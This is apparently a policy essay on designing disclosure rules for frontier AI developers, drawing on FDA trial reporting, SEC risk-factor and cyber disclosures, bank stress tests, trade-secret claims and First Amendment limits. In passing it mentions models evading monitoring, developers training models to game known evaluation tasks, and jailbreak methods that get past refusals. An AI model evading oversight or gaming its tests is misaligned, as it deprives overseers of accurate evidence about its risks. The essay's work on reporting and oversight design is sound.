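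In *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) used the registry's records to check whether sponsors of trials covered by the law had reported results on time. Of 4,209 trials whose results were due, sponsors had reported 1,722 (41%) on time and 2,686 (64%) in total, including late reports. Compliance had not improved since mid-2018. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors. That fits the idea that leverage matters, since a drug company has to deal with the FDA again and a university department may not. But companies also have staff whose job is to file results, which may explain some of the difference.

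The FDA had not fined anyone when the audit appeared. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021. According to Turner and colleagues, more than $5 billion in potential fines had gone uncollected by January 2022, which they attributed to a lack of political will.

In the invented example of the $2 million test, a register discouraged silence because officials could see the missing result and punish it. ClinicalTrials.gov also makes missing results visible. Anyone can look up overdue trials, and Goldacre's group runs a website that finds them automatically, but the sponsor loses almost nothing by leaving the entry blank.

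The law's weak coverage made matters worse. The detailed regulations did not come out until 2016, and a federal court did not rule until February 2020 that the duty also applied to trials from the decade before they took effect. Many trials still fall outside the law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials in the American registry in October 2020 that were overdue by the usual standard, but American law required results from only four of them. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in the registry, although 81% had reported results somewhere within five years. Many of these trials were probably exempt, so the 46% shows how often a doctor can find results in the registry Congress chose, not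 how often the law was broken.

Goldacre argued in *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015) for routine audits and for holding individuals to account. The idea suits AI well because there are few frontier developers, so a public list of overdue reports would be short enough for a journalist to read. The state laws don't assign anyone to keep such a list.

### Promises made at the moment of approval

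The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

By 2022 the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals, and 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials, according to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. The trials for 35 of those had passed their original completion date, a few by more than five years. Many of the drugs were new, so an unfinished trial was not in itself a failing. The late trials are harder to excuse, because the delay let companies keep selling drugs that might not work.

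Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, went on sale in 2011. Results from its confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, showed that it made no difference. The FDA proposed to withdraw it in 2020, the manufacturer objected, and the drug left the market in April 2023. Approval was one reason the trial took so long, because American women were reluctant to risk getting a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug. The researchers therefore recruited mostly abroad.

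Regulators can also relax the standard of evidence after a drug is on the market. Ian Liu, Edward Cliff and Aaron Kesselheim (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer life or better quality of life, for 20 of them, but the FDA had converted 29 to full approval.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to insist that a confirmatory trial is under way before it grants accelerated approval. Congress also required companies to report progress every six months, made it an offence not to pursue the trial diligently, and gave the agency a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug. The power to insist on a trial before approval is likely to matter most. Officials hesitate to withdraw a drug from patients who believe it helps them, but they have no such reason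 to hesitate when asking a company that is still waiting for approval to prove that its trial has started.

An AI developer that releases a model and promises to complete its safety tests later would be in a similar position. Within weeks, other businesses would have built products on the model, and they would join the developer in opposing any attempt to withdraw it. If a statute permits evidence after release at all, it should require the developer to show before release that the testing is funded and has begun.

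### Six more months without competition

Companies used to test few medicines in children, who are a small market and hard to study, so doctors guessed at doses. In 1997, Congress created a reward for doing these studies. If the FDA requests studies in children and the company does them as requested, it gets six more months without generic competition on everything it sells that contains the ingredient, including adult versions.

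The company earns the six months of extra market exclusivity by completing the study, whatever the results, so it has little reason to hide unfavorable findings. In 2001 the FDA told Congress that this reward had done more to produce useful information on children's medicines than any earlier measure.

The reward for testing drugs in children, six more months without generic competition, was also badly matched to the work. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Jennifer Li and colleagues, 2007) estimated costs and returns for nine drugs, with outcomes ranging from a loss of $8.9 million to a profit of $507.9 million. The size of the reward depends on how well the drug sells to adults, regardless of how badly children's doctors need the answer. A company with a best-selling drug will study almost anything, while the owner of an old drug with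 few sales may ignore the request. Patients and insurers fund the reward by paying brand-name prices for six more months.

In 2003 Congress added a requirement that a company seeking approval for a new drug study it in children for the same illness, unless the FDA grants a waiver. The agency may let the company postpone the studies until after the drug is on sale. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2019) tracked 222 postponed studies attached to approvals from 2007 to 2014. By the end of 2017 companies had completed 75 of them, or 34%. During those years the FDA had no legal power to withdraw a drug over a missing child study, which is understandable, since adults needed the drug too.

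The two schemes are hard to compare directly, because companies choose whether to seek the reward and naturally do so for the drugs for which it pays. Still, timing explains the contrast. The company receives the extra six months only after it has handed over the studies, so the reward also works as a kind of gate. In the compulsory scheme, the company already had its approval before it did the work.

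A six-month patent extension would be worth little to AI developers, because a model is out of date within a year. A legislature could instead reward developers for completing a specified test, whatever their score, with benefits such as eligibility for government contracts or a quicker review of their next model. It should fix the value of the reward in advance so that it doesn't grow with the developer's revenue.

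### The cost of waiting

The oldest complaint about the 1962 law is that it keeps good drugs from people who need them. Sam Peltzman (1973) calculated that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the law passed. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which had not passed the same law, but the decline there was smaller, so the law probably caused part of the American decline.

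Drugs now take about eight years to get from the first human tests to approval, and only about one in six is approved. Most of that time goes on trials that would be needed anyway to learn whether the drug worked. The paperwork adds more delay. Chahal and colleagues found that when the FDA refused to review an application and the company later fixed it and won approval, the process took about 16 to 18 months longer than usual. If such a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, more than 1,300 people die because of the delay. Nobody can identify those people, but a patient harmed by an approved drug can be identified and can sue, so officials have reason to worry more about approving too much than about approving too little.

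In the same study, however, four companies insisted on a full review after the FDA had called their applications incomplete, and the agency approved none of the applications. Critics also disagree about which way the agency errs. *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), a report by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for smaller government, attacks the FDA for delays and denials but acknowledges that others commonly criticize it as far too permissive. The record on accelerated approval gives that criticism some support.

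Speed matters at least as much in AI, where an eight-month review could outlast the product's useful life. This is a strong reason not to copy the FDA's procedure, but a weaker objection to a rule that lets companies sell a product as soon as they submit a complete file.

A harder objection is that drug trials have endpoints most doctors accept, such as five-year survival, and AI has no equivalent for catastrophic risk. Researchers cannot run a randomised trial that releases a model in some cities and not others, then compare the number of disasters. Evaluators disagree about which tests matter, and good scores may not predict how a model behaves in use. If a statute told officials to approve only models shown to be safe, they would have no defensible way to decide and would probably either refuse every model or accept whatever the developer sent.

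I find this persuasive against a gate that requires officials to accept the evidence.

That objection is much weaker against a rule that only requires the developer to file its evidence. The FDA's files exposed the swapped outcomes because each company had committed to a main outcome before its trial began, and the comparison would have worked even if doctors had disagreed about whether that outcome was the right one. An AI developer could likewise file its plan with the regulator before testing, listing the model version, the tasks, the conditions and the score it would treat as dangerous. It would then have to file the results of every listed test before it could sell the model. Officials would not have to certify anything, but they would know which tests the developer had planned, which it had dropped, and whether it had changed the danger score.

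A rule that only required developers to file their results before selling a model would still let them release a dangerous one after filing alarming results, so regulators would need a separate power to block the release. The rule also would not cover models that a company never sells. Developers keep training their models after release, whereas an approved drug stays the same molecule. Companies need the FDA's permission to sell an approved drug for a new use, and an AI statute would need a similar rule for how much further training, or which new abilities, would require a new filing.

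## Writing questions that a stock answer cannot satisfy: the record in finance

If officials only receive a developer's evidence and never have to decide whether to accept it, nobody will send back a vague answer, so much depends on how the questions are worded. Financial regulators have decades of experience writing such questions. Some of their rules ask companies to describe risks in their own words, while others set the scenario, units and date and ask only for the figures.

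### How a warning became a shield

In 2005 the SEC told public companies to add a section on "risk factors" to their annual reports, covering the main things that made their shares risky. Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner and now the agency's chair, expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". In a February 2026 speech, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he said that the section is now on average one of the longest in the report, and called it disclosure "written by lawyers for lawyers".

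Lawyers care about the risk-factor section because of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Shareholders often sue when a company's forecast turns out wrong, and the act protects a forecast from such suits if the company publishes it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results differ. Since 2005, companies have mostly relied on the risk-factor section for these cautions.

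Each extra warning therefore costs little compared with the loss it might prevent. Suppose, hypothetically, that a paragraph about a remote risk costs $1,000 to write and cuts the chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit by one in 10,000. The paragraph reduces the expected loss by $5,000, so the lawyer adds it. The same calculation justifies adding a paragraph for each further remote risk, though the reader learns nothing from any of them.

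Congress had tried to prevent this. The report accompanying the 1995 act stated that boilerplate would not qualify for protection. SEC staff also object to some filings, and one reviewer told Eagle Materials, a maker of building materials, that its warning about pension assets was "too broad and generic".

On the whole, though, companies with vague disclosures seem to fare better. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examines more than 500 court opinions from 1996 to 2015 on lawsuits about forecasts. Judges were less likely to find a company's warnings inadequate if the warnings were long and unspecific. One judge, ruling for Motorola, noted that its risk factors were "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages". Another accepted a company's wording because it was almost identical to wording a higher court had approved. The SEC's staff also sent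 fewer critical letters to companies whose risk factors resembled those of their competitors.

These are correlations among companies that differ in many ways, but the mechanism is plausible. A broad warning covers more of what might go wrong, and SEC reviewers, who specialise by industry, probably learn to see the usual wording as normal. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that the firm keeps a database of past disclosures and SEC comments to help clients write their own disclosures.

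Law firms give similar advice. Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* recommends that companies introduce their risk factors as management's beliefs and opinions about the future, with no factual claims about past events. This is sensible advice to a client, but it nearly defeats the purpose of the section for anyone who wanted it to reveal what had already gone wrong.

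The safe harbour did have one benefit for investors. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, found that companies that had not published risk factors before the mandate became more willing to make statements about their future, especially optimistic ones, and that the information available to investors about these companies improved.

### Is there information in the lists?

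Early research suggested that managers' risk disclosures at least partly reflected the risks their companies faced. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) reviews studies that counted risk-related words. Companies with a lot of debt wrote more about debt, and companies that used more risk words later had more volatile share prices.

Hope and colleagues then asked whether the specificity of the descriptions mattered. They used software to count the names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the number of words. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores well on this measure, while a sentence about an unnamed segment that depends on an unnamed supplier scores zero.

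When a company's risk section was more specific, its share price moved more, up or down, in the three days around the filing. To check that this wasn't just because these companies' shares always moved more, the researchers applied each company's 2006 specificity score to the years 2001 to 2004, before the rule existed, and found no effect. They also studied analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who must publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company. The gap between the two valuations predicted how far the share price would stray over the following year, but only for companies with more specific risk sections.

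The score is crude, since a company could raise it by listing the addresses of its offices. Companies also have reasons to be vague. Companies with more to lose from informing competitors wrote vaguer sections, and the price effect appeared only among companies with little to lose. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports controlled experiments in which detail about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, but detail about its consequences made them less willing. A regulator worried about catastrophe mostly wants to hear about consequences, and it can't expect companies to volunteer details that discourage investors.

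The lists also seem to have become less useful. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, found that share, option and bond prices reacted to unexpected risk disclosures from 2006 to 2008, but much less from 2009 to 2014. The decline came largely from newly added risks rather than from text that companies repeated every year. The disclosures also became worse at predicting bankruptcy. A likely reason is that after the financial crisis companies added risks more often for legal protection than because they had learned something new.

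Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) did find information in the filings, in *Lazy Prices*, by looking at how companies edited them. Most companies start from last year's text, so somebody has to decide to change it. The researchers measured how much each report differed from the previous one. One measure counts the fewest edits needed to turn one text into the other, so inserting "worldwide" before "demand" is one edit. A portfolio that bought companies that changed their reports little and bet against those that changed them a lot earned up to 1.88 percentage points a month more than its risk would explain, or over 22% a year.

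*Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that changes to the risk-factor section were more informative than changes to management's discussion of the company's results. Prices did not move when the reports came out, which suggests that investors had not noticed the edits. This may help reconcile the study with Beatty and colleagues' result, because a weak reaction on the day of filing can mean either that the filing contains little or that nobody has compared it with last year's.

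The rule for quarterly reports is more useful because a company has to include only material changes to the risks it has already disclosed, so investors can see what is new without comparing two long documents. According to *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports*, companies that reported changes had lower returns around the filing date than companies that did not.

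### Attempts to shorten the answer

In 2020 the SEC amended its risk-factor rule to require companies to disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones. Companies must also group the risks under headings and put those that could apply to any company at the end, under "General Risk Factors" (Deloitte, 2021). If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Smaller companies need not include risk factors in their annual reports, according to the SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105*.

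*Has the Risk Factors Section Become Shorter?* (2021) asked whether companies would cut their lists to 15 pages to avoid writing the summary. Atkins said that some may have done so, but that many more kept their long lists and added a summary, and that the section grew at many large companies. This is what we would expect from the invented example of the $1,000 paragraph, because the amendment added the cost of a two-page summary and did not change the threat of lawsuits.

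Atkins has suggested two ideas that would go further. One is a standard list of risks common to most companies, such as natural disasters and new laws, published separately so that a company could refer to it and write only about its own particular risks. The other is a new safe harbour that would protect a company from liability for failing to mention how a widely publicised event might affect it, if the event was likely to affect most companies.

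The standard list would move the boilerplate to another document, but the 1995 act would still reward companies for adding their own warnings. The new safe harbour looks more promising because it removes a reason for listing generic risks. Neither idea would give a company a reason to reveal an unusual risk it would prefer not to disclose.

The SEC's formal proposals have mostly concerned which companies must answer. In May 2026 it proposed lighter reporting requirements for all but the largest established companies. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, estimates that about 81% of the domestic companies analysed could leave risk factors out of their regular reports. These companies would at first include GE Vernova, an energy company whose publicly traded shares were worth $144 billion, because it has filed under its own name for less than five years.

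Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*, a law firm's summary of a related plan for half-yearly reports, says companies would still have to disclose material changes to their risk factors. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would not change the risk-factor rule.

### One scenario for nineteen banks

In early 2009 investors knew that American banks had made bad loans, but not which banks could survive them. Every bank could truthfully say that a deeper recession would hurt it. The Federal Reserve and other regulators therefore asked the 19 largest to estimate their losses through the end of 2010 under the same assumptions, including a "more adverse" scenario in which unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010 and house prices kept falling. Supervisors then challenged and adjusted the banks' estimates.

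On 7 May 2009 the regulators published the results for each bank by name. In the more adverse scenario the 19 banks together would lose about $599 billion. Ten of them needed a combined $74.6 billion in extra capital, of which Bank of America needed $33.9 billion. The tables gave expected losses on each type of loan both in dollars and as a share of the loans. On ordinary home mortgages, Bank of America's expected losses were about $22 billion, or roughly 7% of its mortgages, and JPMorgan Chase's were about $19 billion, or roughly 10%. A reader with only the dollar figures would have wrongly concluded that Bank of America had the worse mortgages.

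Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. After allowing for what the market expected, they found that shares in banks with larger shortfalls did worse when the results came out. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner later studied the Federal Reserve's stress tests more generally and found that share prices moved more than usual and trading increased when the results appeared.

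The 2009 stress test usually gets credit for calming the panic, and it probably helped. But the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately, so regulators could publish the results honestly without threatening to destroy a bank. The economy was also close to the bottom of the recession. Nobody can say how much of the recovery came from the published results and how much from the Treasury's backing.

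### The same form with a gentler question

European regulators used a similar format and got much worse results. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and announced that seven had failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

The test had a common scenario, numbers and a pass mark, but its weakness was the choice of scenario. Investors were most afraid that a European government would fail to repay its debts, but the test applied losses only to the government bonds that banks held for trading. It assumed no loss on the bonds that banks planned to keep until they matured, which were most of their government bonds.

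The new European Banking Authority repeated the stress test in July 2011. Eight of 90 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed, with capital of 10.4% of its risk-weighted assets against a pass mark of 5%. Belgium, France and Luxembourg rescued it that October.

One advantage of the 2011 test was that the authority published more than 3,000 figures for each bank, including its holdings of each government's debt. Outsiders who thought the scenario too gentle could therefore apply their own losses to those holdings. Officials choose scenarios under political pressure, and European governments were reluctant to publish a forecast of their own default. Drafters can reduce the damage from a poor choice of scenario by requiring companies to file the inputs as well as the result.

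### One row per loan

Before 2008, investors in mortgage-backed securities, which pay out of the repayments on a pool of home loans, usually received averages for the pool. Averages can hide the risk. In one pool, every loan might be for 75% of the value of the house, while in another, half the loans are for 50% and half for 100%. Both pools average 75%. If house prices then fall by 20%, no borrower in the first pool owes more than the house is worth, but half the borrowers in the second do.

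In 2014 the SEC adopted a rule for public offerings of securities backed by mortgages, car loans and some other assets. Issuers must file data on every loan in the pool in a standard, computer-readable format, with up to 270 fields for each home mortgage, and update the data as borrowers pay or default. The same reforms require the chief executive of the depositor, the company that transfers the loans to the trust issuing the securities, to sign a certificate about the disclosure in many of these offerings.

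A table like this leaves almost no room for boilerplate. A lender can leave a field blank or enter a false figure, but can't fill it with a paragraph about market conditions. Issuers of securities backed by home loans have avoided the rule, which covers public offerings, by selling privately to large investors. Almost none have registered a new security since the crisis. Car lenders kept using the public market and do file the data.

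The European Central Bank tied its disclosure rule to its own lending, which made the rule hard for banks to avoid. Banks often borrow from the central bank and pledge asset-backed securities as collateral. From 2013 it began to require standardised loan-by-loan data before it would accept them. Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman studied loans to small businesses and found that loans made after the reporting rule began were less likely to default, and that losses on defaults were smaller. Banks apparently lent more carefully once outsiders could see each loan. A bank that did not report the data risked losing cheap funding, much as a drug company that files no evidence loses its market.

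### Incident forms and good news

Some information is needed sooner than a yearly table can provide it. Public companies use a short form called the 8-K to announce important events between regular reports. Since December 2023 they have had to use it to report any cyberattack they judge investors would consider important, within four business days of making that judgment. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the attack and its likely effect on the business. It must also explain every year how it manages cyber risk.

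*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) says that this rule has made reporting faster and easier to compare. That may be right, but the paper's source for the claim is the rule itself, which the SEC wrote before any company had filed under it. In the first months, some companies filed under the new heading before deciding whether an attack was important. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, the SEC official in charge of company filings, asked them to use a general heading in such cases so that investors could tell which attacks were serious.

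The timing of the reporting period is a weakness here, as it is in SB 53. The period starts when the company decides that an incident is material. The SEC requires that decision "without unreasonable delay", which leaves much room for dispute.

Enforcement has discouraged the common practice of describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already occurred. The phrase "if an attacker were to gain access" is not literally false, but readers will take it to mean that no attacker has. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies over earlier filings about intrusions linked to a large hacking campaign. One of them, Unisys, paid $4 million for describing cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it already knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data.

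Public companies have no comparable heading for AI. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 of these short filings that mentioned AI, from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model classed 66.6% of the 7,440 with enough text as positive, 18.4% as negative and 15.1% as neutral. Most of the filings announced deals or financial results, and safety rarely came up.

The sorting is rough, because a small language model did it. It would also be odd for companies to publish mostly bad news on a form for business announcements. It is more telling that they used a voluntary catch-all heading more than any other, since companies tend to volunteer what makes them look good. They can't use the cyberattack heading for good news, because it covers only attacks.

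Annual reports mention AI as a risk, but not very usefully. Strauss and colleagues cite one count in which 56% of the 500 largest American companies listed AI as a risk factor in 2024, and an academic study that found companies such as Netflix and Salesforce discussed it only superficially.

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add an AI heading to the short form, for events such as a model failure that misprices loans, and a standing section on AI to the annual report. This would improve on the present filings. But the trigger for reporting would be an effect that investors care about, while frontier AI laws deal mostly with harm to strangers. The largest developers may also not have to file, because private companies don't file these reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the paper appeared in October 2025.

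### What a question needs

The rules that produced usable evidence share several features, and a drafter can write most of these features into a single question. The table applies them to a hypothetical rule about whether a model can break into computer networks.

| Feature | Wording that invites boilerplate | Wording that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Common scenario | "Describe how you assess cyber risk." | "Run the attached 40 network-intrusion tasks with refusal training removed, within the stated limits on time and computing." |
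| Number | "Summarise the results." | "State how many tasks the model completed." |
| Denominator | "Report any successful intrusions." | "For each task, state the number of successes and the number of attempts." |
| Comparison with last year | "Describe your current safeguards." | "Give the same figures for your previous model, recalculated by the current method, and explain any change." |
| Named signatory | "The company believes that it has tested the model appropriately." | "Name the executive who has read the full results and certifies that they are complete." |

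A common scenario matters most. Without one, each developer can choose the test on which its own model looks safest, and even two honest reports cannot be compared. But someone has to choose the scenario, and the European tests show how badly that can be done. AI adds another difficulty, because a developer that knows the tasks can train the model to do well or badly on them. Officials should therefore change the tasks regularly, as the Federal Reserve changes its scenario every year, and keep some of them secret.

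A count of cases needs to come with the number of conversations checked. Suppose developer A reports 5 cases in which its model helped a user attack a network, and developer B reports 20. If A checked 10 million conversations and B checked 200 million, A found one case in every 2 million conversations and B one in every 10 million, so A has the worse rate despite reporting fewer cases. If developers report only totals, B also has a reason to check fewer conversations next year, since that would reduce its total.

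The evidence for asking about changes comes from risk factors, the weakest rule of all. Most of the text in them is there to satisfy lawyers, but the edits were still informative. A regulator can see the edits without special software by requiring a marked-up copy that shows every difference from the last report. Strauss and colleagues propose something similar for AI incidents, in which an unusual jump in figures such as a model's rate of harmful output would prompt the company to consider whether it must report.

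The case for requiring a signature is weaker. When the SEC ordered the heads of large companies to certify their accounts in 2002, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that the stock market hardly reacted. Investors may have thought the accounts were already accurate, or that a signature wouldn't change them. Still, a signature is easy to require. It makes it harder for a company to present a statement about test results as its general opinion, and it shows an investigator whom to question.

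All of this works only for dangers that the drafter has thought of. In 2006, a form designed around the previous crisis would have missed the mortgage crisis, though one that asked about falling house prices might have caught it. So there is a good argument for keeping one open question, provided that the developer can't answer it with a long list. The rule could ask for the three risks that most worry the people who tested the model, ranked, with the evidence for each and what has changed since the last report. A limit of three discourages the developer from mentioning a remote risk, because it would take the place of a serious one. The answer should not protect the developer from lawsuits, since that protection turned "what keeps management up at night" into one of the longest sections of the annual report.

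## Choosing who sees the information

Testers who must name the three risks that worry them most will probably answer more frankly if only officials read the reply. But outsiders can't challenge an answer they never see, and when the FDA kept its refusal letters confidential, companies described them selectively. A drafter therefore has to choose the audience for each piece of information separately.

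### What each audience can do

Members of the public can notice contradictions, even though they can't order a company to do anything and few can check a test score. An employee who knows the company skipped a test will recognise a false claim about it in a published report, but may never see the same claim in a confidential filing. Publication also lets outsiders see what the regulator knew and, if it did nothing, ask why.

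A regulator can demand more detail, compare companies and act. If three developers each report one episode in which a model evaded monitoring, each may think its own was a fluke, and only a regulator that receives all three reports can see a pattern. An auditor can check the underlying records to tell whether a report is true, but usually for only one company at a time.

Drafters most often forget to consider other developers when deciding who should receive risk information. If one company discovers a way to remove its model's safety training, its rivals' models probably have the same weakness, and only the rivals can fix them. Companies are also more reluctant to inform their rivals than anyone else.

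*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a form of tiered disclosure, in which different audiences receive different amounts of the same information. Only governments would receive details of how a company builds and uses a model, such as its architecture, computing power, training data and usage trends. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, incidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would receive its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own.

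To limit embarrassment, companies could remove their names from the copies that rivals and experts receive, but not from those that officials receive. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may sometimes identify the company from its tests. This will happen often because there are so few frontier developers.

The boundary between the tiers is also unclear. In the paper's biosecurity example, only governments receive the list of biological data used in training, but rivals would learn of a company's decisions about which dangerous papers to leave out of that data, because those decisions count as a safeguard. A statute would need a precise definition of each tier, which the paper doesn't give, because a company will put any doubtful item in the more secret one.

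Three of the ten contributors did the work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, and the scheme has no tier for the general public. The state AI laws, by contrast, inform the public and officials but set up no channel for sharing the lessons of an incident with other developers, who will see only the anonymised yearly totals.

The hypothetical test of Model K shows how a drafter could combine the two approaches. The model completed 11 of 40 network-intrusion tasks, and its developer had promised to delay release if it completed 15.

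| Audience | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The score, the previous model's score, the limit of 15 and the name of the laboratory | Compare the result with the company's claims and its next model |
| Regulator | The same, plus the tasks, the number of attempts at each and plans for the next model | Ask questions, compare companies and intervene |
| Auditor | Records of every run, including those the company left out | Find out whether 11 is the true score |
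| Other developers | The method that got past the model's refusals, sent securely | Test their own models for the same weakness |

### When secrecy costs nothing

Companies will claim trade secrets whenever doing so has no downside for them. Under the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that notified the EPA of a new chemical could mark parts of the notice confidential. GAO's 2005 audit reported that about 95% of these notices contained a confidentiality claim. One marked line was enough for a notice to count, so the share of information claimed as confidential could have been much lower. But the EPA couldn't share the marked parts, even with state officials who wanted them for their environmental work.

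The EPA could challenge claims only case by case and had few staff to do it. According to GAO, it challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them. Officials had picked claims that already looked doubtful, so many of the others may have been sound. Still, companies that withdrew a claim as soon as they were asked to justify it probably never had a good reason for making it.

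The act did not let companies keep health and safety studies secret, but they could often hide the name of the chemical. A reader might learn that an unidentified substance had damaged the livers of rats and have no way to avoid it. An AI company could similarly publish an alarming result but attribute it only to "a research model".

The 2016 reform made it harder for companies to keep information secret. They must now justify most secrecy claims when they make them, and the EPA must review nearly all claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the rest. A claim lapses after ten years unless the company justifies it again. The first claims under this rule reached the ten-year limit only in June 2026, so it is too early to measure how much information will be released. The limit should at least end claims that no longer matter, because few companies will pay a lawyer to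 justify secrecy for a product they have stopped selling.

SB 53 copies only part of this. Companies must describe their redactions, but no official has to review the claims behind them, and those claims never lapse. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53* notes that the duty to keep the unredacted original ends after five years. A company could then discard the original, which would make the redaction permanent at the point where a lapse rule would have ended it.

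A better clause would require the company to send the regulator the unredacted text on the day it publishes the redacted version, with a sentence for each redaction on how a competitor or attacker could use the missing detail. Letting redactions last ten years may suit a chemical that sells for half a century, but a model is out of date within a year, so two years would be more than enough. A company whose new models still depended on an old training method could renew the redaction by saying so. The clause should also list what a company can never redact, including which model it tested, the score, and whether the score crossed the company's own limit.

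Drafters can't just abolish trade-secret claims, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court considered what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Disclosure could be a taking if the law had promised confidentiality, but otherwise the company had little basis for a claim. A statute that states in advance what the government will publish is therefore much safer legally than one that changes the terms later.

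### Details that would help an attacker

Some secrecy protects the public. Publishing the exact prompts that led a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus would let others get the same instructions, and a description of the gaps in a company's security would help thieves steal the model.

A score carries less risk. Criminals can use it to choose which model to misuse, but if the model is on sale, they can learn much of this by trying it. They can't try a model that a company uses only internally, so confidentiality is easier to defend for reports on internal use than for reports at release.

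Information can also become less dangerous over time. Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, even if the manufacturer has not fixed it. An AI law could require the same kind of delayed publication for most weaknesses in safeguards, but not for instructions for making a weapon, which remain dangerous indefinitely.

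Kolt and colleagues warn that malicious people might intercept the reports. A regulator that holds every developer's worst findings in one place is an attractive target. In January 2024, hackers broke into a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had taken anything, but it could not rule out that they had seen the files. Officials could instead read the most dangerous material at the company's office and keep only a record of what they had checked.

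### When a disclosure becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies have used it against many disclosure rules. Courts apply one of three tests:

- **Strict scrutiny** applies to most compelled speech outside commerce. The state must show that its rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few rules pass.
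- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to most commercial speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the rule must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** is the easiest to pass. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to demand the missing fact. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a seller's terms if the duty is reasonably related to the state's interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

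Most later disputes have been about which test applies. In 2010 Congress told public companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products, such as tin and gold, had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies that could not rule this out had to say that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The federal appeals court in Washington struck down that requirement in 2014 and again in 2015. It held that *Zauderer* did not extend that far beyond advertising, and that the label made a company "confess blood on its hands". The duties to investigate and file a report survived. The court accepted requiring companies to report facts, but objected to making them state a moral judgment that the government had written.

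Rulings on Proposition 65 warnings depend on whether the science is disputed. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, but the EPA and most other regulators disagreed. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that the state could not require a cancer warning for glyphosate, even one that mentioned the dispute. In 2025 a district judge permanently barred new lawsuits over missing cancer warnings about acrylamide, which forms when people fry or bake starchy food. By contrast, in 2019 the Ninth Circuit let the city of Berkeley require phone shops to tell buyers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal exposure guidelines. That notice relied on the undisputed content of the guidelines, despite disagreement over whether phones cause cancer.

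Two decisions in 2024 extended the argument beyond warnings. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other categories of content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith wrote for the Ninth Circuit that these reports were not commercial speech, because they revealed a company's opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail it. It rejected California's objection that companies only had to report policies they already had.

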